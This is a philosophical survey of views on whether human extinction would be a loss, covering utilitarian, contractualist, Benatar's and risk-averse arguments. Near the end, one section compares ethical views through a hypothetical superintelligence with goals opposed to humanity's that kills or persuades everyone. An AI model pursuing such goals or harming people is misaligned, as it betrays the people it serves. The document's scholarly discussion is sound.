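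A common objection to utilitarianism is that we have reason to make people happy, but not to create happy people. Clifton points out that we likewise have reason to help people become rational, but not to create rational people. Teaching a child to think benefits that child, but conceiving a child who will one day think doesn't save anyone from a life without reason.

A defender could say that the world is better with reasoning in it, whether or not this benefits anyone. But a utilitarian can say the same about happiness, and it would be odd to accept this defence for reason and reject it for happiness, which is at least obviously good for whoever has it.

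Clifton's other objection to the utilitarian view, about dystopias, also seems stronger when applied to reason. On the total view, a dystopia would be worth preserving only if life there were worth living, but miserable people can reason perfectly well. The secret police plan their arrests carefully, and the prisoners work out how to make their bread last. If all that mattered was that rational activity continued, there would be a strong reason to preserve such a society even if everyone in it wished they had never been born.

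One could exclude the secret police by counting only *good* reasoning, such as reasoning that leads to knowledge or just laws. But then knowledge and justice would explain most of what we lose when reason disappears.

How much reasoning there has to be also matters. If it is enough for someone somewhere to be reasoning, the two survivors in Last Man Standing would secure everything that matters. If more is better, we again have to add up value across everyone who might ever live, which many supporters of this view hoped to avoid.

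Clifton doesn't infer that the utilitarians are right. He thinks that their critics should investigate a different alternative.

### Unfinished business

In 1978 Jonathan Bennett wrote that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because people had started long projects and not completed them. His feeling was like that of concertgoers who don't want the music to last for ever but would be upset if it stopped in the middle of a movement. Bennett rejected the argument from the happiness of possible people, and regarded his hope that humanity would continue as a personal preference.

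In *Unfinished Business*, Jonathan Knutzen (2023) tries to turn this feeling into a reason that others could share. He proposes that extinction would be bad because it would prevent certain further developments in human culture that would be good. Chimpanzees live much as they did millions of years ago, so we can largely predict what they will be doing in 200 years. Humans build on what they learn from earlier generations. Our ancestors took about a million years to move from one type of stone tool to the next, but most of science is only a few centuries old. Knutzen concludes that people have barely begun to explore what they can do.

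We can't infer from recent progress how much is left to achieve, because a long plateau might follow a burst of discovery. Knutzen does not think progress is inevitable, and warns that the story could turn out badly. He argues only that it seems worth continuing from where we are now.

Knutzen then asks which unfinished tasks give humanity a reason to continue. He thinks that only something like sending another probe into space could do so, for instance because it might help us find out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere. Feeding everyone may be more important, but hunger is a reason to feed whoever exists, and there would be no hunger if nobody existed.

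This goes against Parfit's suggestion that the loss of progress towards a just world is one of the things that would make extinction so terrible. Knutzen is right that extinction would end injustice, but it wouldn't create a just society. If there is something admirable about people living together as equals, beyond the absence of oppression, an empty planet would lack it. Knutzen could perhaps accept this by counting such a society among the things that make life worth living, as he does with friendship.

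If humanity's projects can be completed, they also give us a reason to survive only until then. If they can't, humanity will leave business unfinished whenever it ends, and we need another explanation for why ending in a million years would be better than ending next year. Knutzen can answer that more progress is better even if there is always more to make. But then the amount people achieve is what matters, whether or not they finish anything.

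Knutzen thinks that such achievements would make human history more "collectively meaningful". Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, replies that if this is like the meaningfulness of an individual life, it gives us substantially different reasons to prevent extinction from the ones Knutzen describes. A woman who dies with a half-written novel may have had a very meaningful life, and living another ten years and finishing the book might not have made it much more meaningful.

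Knutzen suspects that we have at least a weak reason to create happy people, and says his account of unfinished business could either replace that reason or add to it.

### Obligations to past generations

Kaczmarek and Beard (2020), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that causing our own extinction would wrong the dead, even if everyone alive freely agreed to it. Many people gave up their livelihoods or their lives for the good of posterity, and causing our own extinction would make those sacrifices less morally worthwhile.

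The argument is useful to someone with a person-affecting view, because it concerns people who really existed. It is also compatible with Kahane's claim that extinction can't remove the intrinsic value of the past. A soldier's courage may be just as good in itself whatever happens afterwards, even if the worth of dying for a cause depends partly on what comes of it.

But it is unclear how long the benefits of a sacrifice have to last. Someone who died fighting the Nazis helped free the people then alive and several generations after them. If humanity died out peacefully in 2200, that sacrifice would still have achieved a great deal. Most people who make sacrifices for their descendants presumably want them to have good lives, and may not have any wish about what happens in the year 10,000.

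The dead also can't decide everything for the living. Parents who worked two jobs so that their daughter could become a doctor have a claim on her gratitude, but she may still choose to become a painter. Their sacrifice is at most one consideration among others. The same seems true of our debt to earlier generations, unless ending humanity is so drastic that their hopes count for more.

Suppose we discovered that all our ancestors had been completely selfish. On this argument alone, we would then owe them nothing, and nobody from the past could object to our extinction. It is hard to believe that extinction would then be much less bad. Kaczmarek and Beard may have found one thing wrong with causing extinction, but it doesn't look like the main thing. Knutzen is also sceptical that what we owe the dead explains why extinction is bad.

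### How much our lives depend on later ones

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine they will live out their lives normally, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In a second scenario, which he takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but everyone has become infertile. He thinks that in either case much of what we do would seem pointless. A search for a cancer cure that might take fifty years is an obvious example, but he suspects people would also lose some interest in art, scholarship and even ordinary pleasures.

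Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, describes Scheffler as arguing that we value the future even more than the present, though we don't immediately notice this and our behaviour often suggests the opposite. The “afterlife” in the title is the survival of other people after our own deaths.

That conclusion is stronger than the scenarios support. A violinist can't play in a room without air, but she doesn't value air more than music. We may depend on future people in a similar way, and care about them mainly because things we care about more require them.

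It also matters who suffers the loss. Most of the harm in the infertility scenario falls on the last generation, who live knowing that nobody will follow them. Someone with the equivalence view can accept this, because it is part of the harm of Going Extinct. To find a further harm, we have to imagine people who never learn what is coming. A researcher who dies a day before the asteroid hits, believing that her discovery will save millions, has arguably still failed at what she was trying to do.

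Scheffler can't mean that the worth of *everything* we do depends on later generations. If each generation's activities were worthwhile only when the next generation's were, the last generation's would be worthless, and so would those of the generation before it, all the way back to us. Since humanity will almost certainly end at some point, nothing we do now would be worthwhile.

So the dependence must be partial. Suppose that each generation gets 40% of the value of its activities whatever happens next, and that the other 60% depends on how worthwhile the next generation's activities are. (The percentages are invented.) The value for the generations nearest the end is then:

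| Generation | Calculation | Share of full value |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.4 | 40% |
| Second to last | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 | 64% |
| Third to last | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.64 | 78% |
| Tenth to last | 1 − 0.6¹⁰ | 99% |

The shortfalls add up to about one and a half generations' worth of value, whether humanity ends next century or in a million years. Dependence of this kind would make extinction bad whenever it happened, but would give no impartial reason to postpone it. People alive now would still much prefer it to happen later.

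Scheffler gives other reasons to postpone humanity's end. One is that people are attached to particular ways of life and tend to want what they value to continue. Knutzen objects that this explanation is conservative, because a culture that never changed again would satisfy that desire just as well, except to the extent that people happen to value progress. Scheffler also holds a view close to Frick's, that humanity has a value that doesn't depend on anyone's attachments, and that this value gives us reason to extend the chain of generations indefinitely, in conditions where people can flourish.

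The philosopher Cholbi agrees with Scheffler that we have reason to hope that others will live after us, but denies that this requires Scheffler's conservative outlook on value. He traces their disagreement to deeper questions about how value relates to time.

### Weighing humanity against the people in it

Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard all hold that humanity's survival has some value beyond the well-being of future people. They also accept that this well-being matters, since none of them wants humanity to continue regardless of how those people would fare. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues that they can't plausibly combine these two claims. He defends a simpler view, on which the value of survival is just the total well-being of the people who would live.

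Fanciullo begins with a future in which people go on being born but every life is miserable and always will be. In the alternative, people stop being born and humanity dies out by about 2200, without anyone dying early. He thinks extinction is clearly better. He expects people who believe in an additional value to agree, and to say the same about a future in which every life is just barely not worth living. But if every life is just barely worth living, survival is better.

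He then imagines moving from the good future to the bad one by changing one life at a time. To see the problem, suppose there will be 1,000 future lives, each worth +1 or −1, and extinction is worth 0. The fourth column adds 200 for the survival of humanity, and the last column adds it only when total well-being isn't negative.

| Good lives | Bad lives | Well-being alone | With 200 added | With 200 added on condition |
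|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | 198 | −2 |
| 400 | 600 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −800 | −1,000 |

If only well-being counts, extinction becomes better than survival as soon as bad lives outnumber good ones. If survival itself adds a value of 200, it remains better than extinction until there are 600 bad lives. With a value of 100, the switch would come at 550 bad lives, and with 600, at 800. Nobody has given a reason for choosing 200, and Fanciullo says that any such choice looks arbitrary.

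Someone could avoid choosing a number by saying that survival stops being better once total well-being turns negative. Fanciullo replies that humanity's supposedly great value would then make a difference only when good and bad lives balance exactly. Changing a single life from barely good to barely bad would cancel that value.

A subtler answer is that we can't compare the outcomes precisely. Fanciullo borrows an example from Parfit, who compared the genius of Einstein with that of Bach. Neither seems greater, but they aren't exactly equal, since one more good paper by Einstein wouldn't have put him ahead. Perhaps survival with 501 bad lives and extinction are related in the same way. Fanciullo accepts that this is coherent, but a similar problem remains. If a future with 1,000 bad lives is definitely worse than extinction, there must be a smallest number of bad lives that makes survival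 definitely worse, and that number is just as hard to identify.

This is a good reason to ask believers in humanity's value for more detail, but it isn't a very strong reason to think they are wrong. Almost anyone who values more than one thing faces the same difficulty. People who care about both liberty and safety can't say exactly how many burglaries would justify a curfew, but nobody infers that only one matters.

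Adding up well-being is difficult too. The table gives each life a number, but in reality someone would have to decide how many months of toothache cancel out a happy marriage, and how bad a life has to be before it isn't worth living. Those decisions could look as arbitrary as the choice of 200.

Fanciullo admits he hasn't shown that the additional value isn't real. There may be a fact about how much humanity's survival is worth, even if we have no principled way to discover it. But he thinks we should be suspicious of such a value when a simpler view is available.

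### Value with conditions

Fanciullo later became more sympathetic to some of these views. In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), he distinguishes *outright* value views, on which humanity's survival always has its additional value, from *conditional* ones, on which it has that value only if some condition holds. He argues that the recent objections are a problem for outright views, but that many conditional views avoid them entirely.

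Frick had allowed for both possibilities when he wrote that, if our descendants' lives were not worth living, our reason to ensure humanity's survival would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled". Humanity still has its value if that reason is outweighed by the suffering, but if the reason is cancelled, there is nothing left to weigh against the suffering.

In the last column of the table, survival adds nothing once total well-being is negative, so we no longer have to ask how much suffering it could justify. Humanity's value need not be tiny, though. If we replaced 200 with a million in that column, extinction would become better at the same point. Fanciullo's earlier complaint that the additional value would amount to no more than the difference of one life therefore seems to confuse how large a value is with how easily it can disappear.

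Conditional views have drawbacks as well as advantages, and Fanciullo ends with a challenge that he thinks they still have to meet. One drawback is that they let a slight change in one person's life greatly reduce the value of the whole future, which is hard to believe. In the table, that value falls from 200 to −2 when one life among a thousand goes from barely good to barely bad. If humanity's value were a million, the fall would be far larger.

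The value could instead fade gradually as lives get worse, which would remove the sudden drop, but the rate of fading may be as arbitrary as the choice of 200 was. A condition could also concern something other than total well-being, such as whether people are free or still have a culture. This would fit Finneron-Burns's cases better, because a population could be quite contented after the Stupid Virus and still lack what made humanity special.

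These disputes matter less if nearly all future lives will be good, since survival is then better with or without an additional value. They matter more when survival requires sacrifices. Finneron-Burns observes that we could lengthen humanity's lifespan by making individuals worse off, for instance if preventing a climate catastrophe required them to give up travel, meat and washing machines. She isn't sure whether humanity's value could outweigh severe suffering among its members. Anyone who thinks it could needs at least a rough idea of how much suffering would be too much.

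## The view that the loss would not be unique, or would be no loss

Many philosophers who strongly want to prevent a nuclear war deny that human extinction would make it any worse. If everyone freely stopped having children, a philosopher might say that this wronged nobody and still regret the loss of something valuable. A stronger claim is that nothing valuable would be lost, and a still stronger one is that extinction would make the world better.

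### What anyone could reasonably object to

In 2017 Finneron-Burns approached the question through *contractualism*, the moral theory of T. M. Scanlon. On this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can reject a principle, and they have to do so because of what it would mean for them. She considers four reasons for thinking it wrong to cause or allow extinction:

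1. Millions of possible people would never be born.
2. Rational life and civilisation would come to an end.
3. People alive at the time would be hurt or killed.
4. People alive at the time would be psychologically harmed.

She argues that contractualism admits only the last two reasons. People who are never born have no point of view from which to object. If they could object, we would be acting wrongly almost all the time, since even a couple who had as many children as they could would leave most of their possible children unconceived. Civilisation has no point of view either. A historian may grieve that nobody will read her books, but that grief falls under the fourth reason.

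An objection can also be outweighed by a stronger one. Finneron-Burns discusses Crake, a character in a Margaret Atwood novel who tries to wipe out humanity to protect the environment. Even if Crake can't live a fulfilling life while people damage the planet, his victims have a far stronger objection to being killed.

So extinction can be wrong even if it is painless. Killing everyone in their sleep would take the rest of their lives from them without their consent, and secretly sterilising them would frustrate those who wanted children. But if everybody agreed to stop having children, and nobody suffered as a result, there would be no one to object and extinction would not be wrong. That condition is hard to meet, because even a single couple who wanted a child could object to being stopped, and so could an old person left with no one to look after them.

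Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that contractualism itself doesn't prevent us from giving weight to merely possible people. Doing so need not imply that we constantly wrong possible children by not having them, because their claims might nearly always lose to those of people who don't want to be parents. Finneron-Burns can answer that a complaint needs somebody to make it, and that if humanity dies out, these possible people will never exist.

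That seems right about complaints, but it limits what her argument can establish. Contractualism is a theory of what people owe one another, and it doesn't rank outcomes from best to worst. A contractualist could agree that voluntary extinction wrongs nobody and still believe that it removes everything of value from the universe.

To deny that extinction is a loss, one also needs a view about value, and most equivalence theorists rely on something like a person-affecting view. Thornley (2024) argues in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* against every view that permits but does not require us to create people who would have good lives. Suppose a couple could have a child whose lifetime well-being would be 1 or a different child whose well-being would be 9. A *narrow* view lets them choose the first child, who would have no complaint about existing. A *wide* view lets them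 have neither child, but requires them to choose the second if they have either.

Thornley argues that both kinds of view force a choice between three unattractive conclusions. A wide view gets into trouble if the couple decide about each child at different times. Suppose they have already had the first child. If they must now have the second, an earlier choice has created a duty to bring someone into existence. If they needn't, they can reach an outcome in two steps that the view forbids them to choose in one. A defender can reply that the total view's Repugnant Conclusion is no easier to accept, so this is a serious objection to person-affecting views but perhaps not a decisive one.

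### Whether it matters when humanity ends

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal standpoint it doesn't matter when humanity disappears, because some generation has to be the last and will suffer whatever comes with that. Handfield, in *A good exit*, quotes Lenman's remark that the timing "makes no very obvious difference".

Suppose each generation has a well-being of 5, except for the last, which has 4 because nobody will carry on its projects. The shortfall is 1 whether humanity ends in 2200 or in a million years.

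Lenman thinks the timing of extinction does matter to particular people. He compares our dismay at the thought of it to that of a couple who had planned on children and learn that they can't have any. He considers wanting successors a decent part of an ordinary life, but only within limits, and he thinks the desire has become pathological in people who have children regardless of how much those children will suffer. If a whole generation no longer wanted successors, voluntary extinction would cause no dismay, and Lenman would find little else in it to regret.

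An obvious reply is that dying at 20 is much worse than dying at 80, even though everybody dies. Lenman could answer that a person wants to go on living and enjoys the extra years, whereas a species does neither. But on the total view, the good lives in the extra generations add value even if a species wants nothing, and in the example a million years would contain vastly more of them. Lenman's conclusion follows only if those lives add no value, which his opponents deny.

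Handfield has an objection that doesn't depend on the total view. Suppose the present generation has a welfare of 4 if it is the last, and 5 if it has successors. The successors would have 4, which isn't worse for them because they would otherwise not have existed. The same is true of each later generation. So at every point, postponing the end would benefit somebody and leave nobody worse off.

This argument answers Lenman on his own terms, but it also favours postponing extinction when life is getting worse, because person-affecting reasons of this kind give little weight to the suffering of people who would exist only if extinction were postponed. Handfield expects that the longer humanity lasts, the more likely it is that ending it would be better from an impartial point of view. People might then be torn between attachment to their own projects and a duty to be the last generation.

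In *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, Trisel (2004) agrees with Lenman about the impersonal standpoint and thinks people exaggerate what they personally have at stake. Most goals, such as getting married or writing a book, don't require anyone to be alive in a thousand years. Wanting to leave a permanent trace is like wanting to jump to the Moon, and we don't grieve that we can't do that.

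Trisel also cites the economist Lester Thurow, who heard a speaker compare the Earth's 4.5 billion years to a flight around the world. Thurow decided he didn't care whether humanity stayed on the plane for another eight feet (about 270 years on that scale) or another three times around. His reaction is evidence that a sensible person can be indifferent to the distant future, but not that the distant future has no value, since many sensible people are also indifferent to famines abroad.

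### Making up for the loss

One can accept that extinction would be a real loss but deny that it would be a special one. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, argues that extinction is bad only because it harms the living and prevents well-being. Large enough benefits to people now alive could therefore make up for it.

The size of the benefits needed to offset extinction depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ good lives, each of 8 billion people would need a benefit worth 1.25 million good lives. But if humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, so that we can expect only about 4 billion future lives, each person would need a benefit worth half a life. Da Silva is right that the loss can be offset in principle, though on the larger estimate of future lives it is hard to imagine a benefit that would be enough.

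He adds that his view explains why the last person's death doesn't seem to be the worst death in history. A further-loss theorist can explain this too. A last survivor who can't have children can't continue humanity, so humanity's future is already lost before that person dies.

### Benatar's asymmetry

Pro-extinctionists go further than any of these writers. David Benatar's best-known argument, from his 2006 book *Better Never to Have Been*, compares a person's existence with that person's never having existed:

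| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar thinks that never existing is better than existing when it comes to pain, because it avoids pain. He thinks that existing has no real advantage when it comes to pleasure, because the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out on it. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm. If so, we should stop having children, and humanity would die out.

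The argument applies only to starting lives and not to ending them, because death would deprive existing people of pleasure. Benatar accepts only what he calls a "dying-extinction", in which people stop reproducing, and rejects a "killing-extinction". He also allows that it might be right to create a few more people to reduce the misery of the final generation, so that humanity shrinks in phases.

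Benatar defends the table by pointing out how much it would explain, including the common view that we must avoid creating miserable people but needn't create happy ones. It would also explain why we are sorry for people who suffer in distant countries but don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

However, Benatar seems to judge the two entries in the right-hand column by different standards. He counts the absence of pain as good even though nobody is there to enjoy it. By that standard, the absence of pleasure should be bad even though nobody is there to miss it. If we instead require somebody to be affected, neither absence is good or bad. Benatar can answer that neither alternative explains our judgements about procreation as well as his asymmetry does. But those judgements have another plausible explanation, which is that the duty not to harm people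 is stronger than the duty to benefit them.

The argument also implies that a life of perfect bliss except for a single pinprick is worse than no life. Benatar accepts this. He adds that real lives contain far more pain, and that people fail to notice how badly their own lives are going. This second claim could support his conclusion without the asymmetry, but it is an empirical claim that most people reject about their own lives.

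If Benatar is right, the good things in human life would disappear with us, but their absence wouldn't be bad. He therefore denies that their disappearance would be a loss, as well as that voluntary extinction wrongs anyone.

### Suffering and the destruction of the world

*Negative utilitarianism* is the view that we should minimise suffering. Some versions use happiness to break ties, and weaker views give suffering more weight than happiness. On the strict version, a lifeless world is as good as a world can be, because it contains no suffering.

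R. N. Smart raised the standard objection to strict negative utilitarianism in 1958. If a ruler had a weapon that could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly, the theory would tell him to use it. Contractualists and Benatar would consider this monstrous because nobody had agreed to die. A strict negative utilitarian can object to the killing only if it would lead to more suffering.

Bernard Williams made a related point against impartial morality in general. In a passage quoted in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024), he imagined taking in all the suffering of every creature at a given moment. If we could do that and were guided by it, he wrote, "surely we would annihilate the planet, if we could".

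Negative utilitarians can answer that an attempt to destroy the world would probably fail and cause enormous suffering, so they have good reason to cooperate with others instead. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher sympathetic to suffering-focused ethics, argues that traditional utilitarianism faces a similar objection, because it would recommend killing everyone if happier beings could replace them. Someone who thinks that only suffering matters to the value of outcomes can also still hold that killing people violates their rights.

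The first answer makes the objection less urgent but doesn't remove it, since Smart stipulated that the weapon works. The second shows at most that the objection also applies to other views. The third is the most convincing, but it requires giving up the utilitarian part of the theory. Someone who accepts it can condemn the ruler for wronging people and still believe that the empty world would be best. Knutsson says that an empty world is the best possible one, but he doesn't call it good.

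People can wonder whether the world is worth continuing without thinking that only suffering matters. The philosopher Roger Crisp asks whether future suffering might outweigh the good. He claims only that extinction might be good, and that people should think about this much more than they have.

Part of the difficulty is how to count the worst experiences. Some survivors of torture say that nothing in normal life compares with it. If no number of pleasant afternoons could make up for an hour of it, adding more happy people to the future may not help, because more people usually means more victims. This is another lexical ranking, like the one that places any mind above any number of canyons, and it has a similar problem. There would have to be a pain somewhere between a toothache and torture that enough pleasure could outweigh, and a very slightly worse pain that no amount of pleasure could.

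Trisel thinks that if everyone wished they had never been born, there would be many more suicides. This is decent evidence against the claim that *all* lives are bad, but weaker than it looks, because people also stay alive out of fear or for the sake of their families. It also doesn't show whether the good lives make up for the terrible ones.

It also leaves out animals. Farmers kill tens of billions of them every year, many after short lives in cramped sheds, so a calculation that includes animals could easily come out negative even if nearly every human is glad to be alive. Trisel cites the philosopher Paul Taylor, who thought the rest of Earth's living community would probably be better off without us. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose members want people to stop having children, takes the same view.

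Wild animals would still suffer if humans went extinct. Eduard von Hartmann, a nineteenth-century German pessimist, recognised this problem. He wanted all life in the universe to end, and concluded that people should keep developing science and civilisation until they found a way to bring this about. So a pessimist who cares about every creature may have a reason to want humanity to survive for now.

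On these views, the end of humanity would be a gain *overall*. In posing his question, Crisp allows that friendship and music have positive value and that extinction would destroy them, whereas strict negative utilitarians recognise no positive value to lose.

### Extinction as a way of avoiding risk

Even someone who gives happiness as much weight as suffering might have a reason to favour extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a donor choosing between two charities. The Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity, while the Happy Future Fund tries to prevent extinction. Each can change the chance of extinction in the coming century by 1 in 100,000. Pettigrew measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life, and the last column gives the weight each future receives from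 a moderately risk-averse person:

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 6.7 million |

If we multiply values by probabilities, the Happy Future Fund is clearly better. A donation to it adds about a billion happy years, mostly because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

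But reasonable people don't always maximise the expected value. A birdwatcher might choose a nature reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species over one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits this, by giving worse outcomes more weight than their probability and better outcomes less:

weight of an outcome = R(chance of doing at least that well) − R(chance of doing better)

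R is a function that expresses a person's attitude to risk. The table uses R(p) = p¹·⁵, which describes someone who would prefer 36 new species for certain to an even chance of 100 or none. With these weights, the happy future counts for about a fifth as much as the miserable one. Preventing extinction makes both more likely, so the donor should support the Quiet End Foundation.

Pettigrew then argues that the same may be true of donors who enjoy taking risks. He imagines a climber leading seven others, all roped together. She has to decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch, and she can't consult them. Five of the eight would accept the risk and three would not. He thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could seriously harm other people, the preferences of the more cautious among them deserve extra weight. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too.

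He argues that the chance of a happy future may not be worth the risk of a miserable one. He doesn't deny that extinction would mean losing the happy future, and he doesn't conclude that anyone should end humanity. Many readers will take the argument to refute the assumptions about value or morality behind it, and he remains neutral on whether it does.

The recommendation stays the same under large changes in the probability of extinction, but it is more sensitive to what else has value. If art and science made the happy future about three times as valuable, without making the miserable one any worse, the recommendation would switch to the Happy Future Fund. With R(p) = p¹·⁶, they would have to make the happy future about nine times as valuable. Pettigrew also considers the view that humanity has final value. He thinks people are valuable because of what they can do with their abilities,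 which they never get to do in the miserable future.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply in the same issue of *The Monist* and dispute every step. They think the climber should turn back because it is wrong to expose people to serious harm without their consent, not because she must adopt their attitude to risk. This also explains why a surgeon who doesn't know how cautious a patient is may still perform a risky but promising operation if the patient has agreed to it.

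They also find it unworkable to defer to people whose attitudes to risk depend on what we choose. Suppose a woman could have a child now, who would grow up cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life. If she waits, she would have a different child, who would grow up to love risk and be certain of a satisfactory life. If she defers to the attitude of whichever child she has, she should have had the other, because a cautious person would prefer the certain outcome and a bold one the gamble. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for Others' Risk Attitudes and the Long-Run Future*, similarly argues that no known way of combining people's attitudes gives acceptable results when the choice affects who will exist.

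The most practical objection is that extinction is a poor way to prevent a miserable future. If someone can reduce the chance of permanent tyranny by a given amount, it is better to raise the chance of a decent future by that amount than the chance of extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. Since people won't all voluntarily stop having children, anyone trying to hasten extinction would probably have to use weapons or wreck the climate, and a failed attempt might produce the miserable future they were trying to avoid.

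Pettigrew considered a fund that improves the future as well as making it more likely. He allowed the Quiet End Foundation to do the same, and found that a sufficiently cautious donor would still prefer the foundation. But he compared only these two charities, and neither works *solely* on preventing misery. A very cautious donor should probably support a charity that does.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out another oddity. Suppose that our planet and another each face the same fate, with a 70% chance of utopia and a 30% chance of dystopia. We could die out now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting us end both civilisations. With utopia worth 100, dystopia −100 and R(p) = p², dying out now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. So a person who thinks the gamble too dangerous for either planet should still choose to die out now, giving up the chance to stop it on the other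 planet. Someone who wants to prevent suffering has a reason to wait, much as von Hartmann thought, but extreme caution about risk can remove that reason.

### Extinction caused by a superintelligence

Torres's 2025 paper applies these disagreements to an artificial superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours. Torres doubts that such a system is likely to destroy humanity but uses it to compare the three families of views, since it could conceivably do so in very different ways:

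| What the system does | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinction view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone violently | Terrible because of the suffering and deaths | Terrible, and losing the future may be far worse | Terrible for the victims, but the world is better afterwards |
| Kills everyone instantly and without warning | Bad if a painless death harms the person who dies | Very bad in any case | For most, still wrong, but the world is better afterwards |
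| Persuades everyone, with good arguments, to stop having children | Not bad | Possibly a colossal loss | An improvement |

Nearly everyone, including most pro-extinctionists, condemns violent extinction. Torres thinks people underestimate how strongly the equivalence view can condemn it. Nobody can really imagine 8 billion deaths. The victims also couldn't take comfort, as victims of an ordinary disaster can, in the thought that it isn't the end of the world. Knowing that everyone they loved and everything they had worked for was about to vanish might cause more despair than any earlier catastrophe did.

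The views can still lead to different policies. Suppose a government can afford only one of two safety measures. The first takes two percentage points off the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 99% of people, and the second takes one point off the chance of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the first saves about 158 million lives on average and the second saves 80 million. An equivalence theorist should choose the first. A further-loss theorist who expects a long and happy future should probably choose the second, if the survivors of the smaller catastrophe would be likely to recover.

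## Whether other minds exist or would take our place

Value could survive human extinction if other civilisations exist or would arise after us. People who argue about extinction usually compare a future with humans to a future without them, and leave out the rest of the universe. Kahane thinks that how much our extinction would matter on the cosmic scale depends mainly on whether we are alone.

### If we are alone, and if we are not

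Kahane argues that if minds exist only on Earth, what happens here determines how good the whole universe is. People could make the universe bad by creating hell on Earth, and the extinction of all life here might end value everywhere. He assumes that if other minds exist, there are a great many of them. In that case, our extinction would make little difference to the value of the whole universe, especially if more advanced civilisations had already surpassed our best achievements.

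The blog post *Anybody Out There?* compares this with losing an early copy of *Hamlet*, which would matter less if several other Elizabethan playwrights had been as good as Shakespeare.

When Kahane asks whether we are alone, "we" includes the other animals on Earth. If humans died out and elephants didn't, some value would remain. To conclude that most of it had gone, he needs the further premise that human intelligence has a special value. He expects nearly everyone to accept this, though a few people think that human intelligence adds nothing, or that the biosphere is what really matters.

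Importance in Kahane's sense is comparative. Suppose human extinction would destroy 100 units of value. Ignoring other animals, that is all the value in the universe if we are alone, but only 0.0001% of it if ours is one of a million equally good civilisations. The loss is 100 units in both cases. The existence of billions of other people doesn't make a death less bad for the person who dies, and murder hasn't become less serious as the world's population has grown.

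Our share of the total might still matter if we had to divide our help between civilisations, as a hospital divides its beds between patients. But we can't help aliens we have never detected, so their existence gives us no reason to do less for Earth. Kahane says being alone would give our efforts to survive "a cosmic urgency". If this means we would have more to lose, and not just a bigger share of the total, then either rarity must make us more valuable or being alone must mean that nobody would take our place.

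### Whether rarity makes minds more valuable

Kahane thinks that rarity makes us more valuable. A fragment of an ancient statue is worth more if few others like it exist, and more still if it is the only one. Similarly, he argues, the emptier the universe is, the more special we are. This extra value is final but not intrinsic, like that of a rare stamp.

The value a civilisation gains from being the only one can't be very large without strange consequences. Suppose a civilisation is worth 100 because of the lives in it, and being the only one adds 300. A universe with one civilisation is then worth 400. If a second one appears, neither is unique any more, and the universe is worth only 200. Destroying either of them would double the value of the universe, which is absurd.

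One way to avoid this is to make the bonus a fixed 300 that all civilisations share. The universe is then worth 400 with one civilisation and 500 with two. Destroying one of the two loses 100, while destroying the last one loses 400, so the last loss would clearly be unlike any other. But the 300 now looks like the value of there being any civilisation at all, rather than a bonus for rarity, and someone could believe in that value without thinking that scarcity improves anything.

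The same explanation fits more familiar cases. Many people would mind the death of the last tiger more than the death of one tiger among thousands. The last tiger's death also ends a species, though the tiger itself doesn't suffer more and needn't be a better tiger. Rarity by itself doesn't seem to add value, since nobody values a disease more for being rare.

If what matters is losing the last of a kind, then how much human extinction matters depends on which kinds of things only humans have. Aliens might also have music and mathematics, but they very probably don't have Yoruba or the blues. So human extinction would destroy something unique even in a universe full of other minds, though it would not destroy everything of value.

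### Fermi's question

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) explain in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that even slow ships could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, about a hundredth of its age. An early spacefaring species would therefore have had plenty of time to get here.

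People often estimate the number of civilisations in our galaxy with the *Drake equation*, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life starts, and how long a detectable civilisation lasts. Most people put in one best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that using single guesses makes our failure to detect other civilisations look far more puzzling than it is.

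They illustrate the mistake with nine factors that each have a best guess of 0.1. Multiplying these gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But suppose we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2. If we draw each factor at random from that range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

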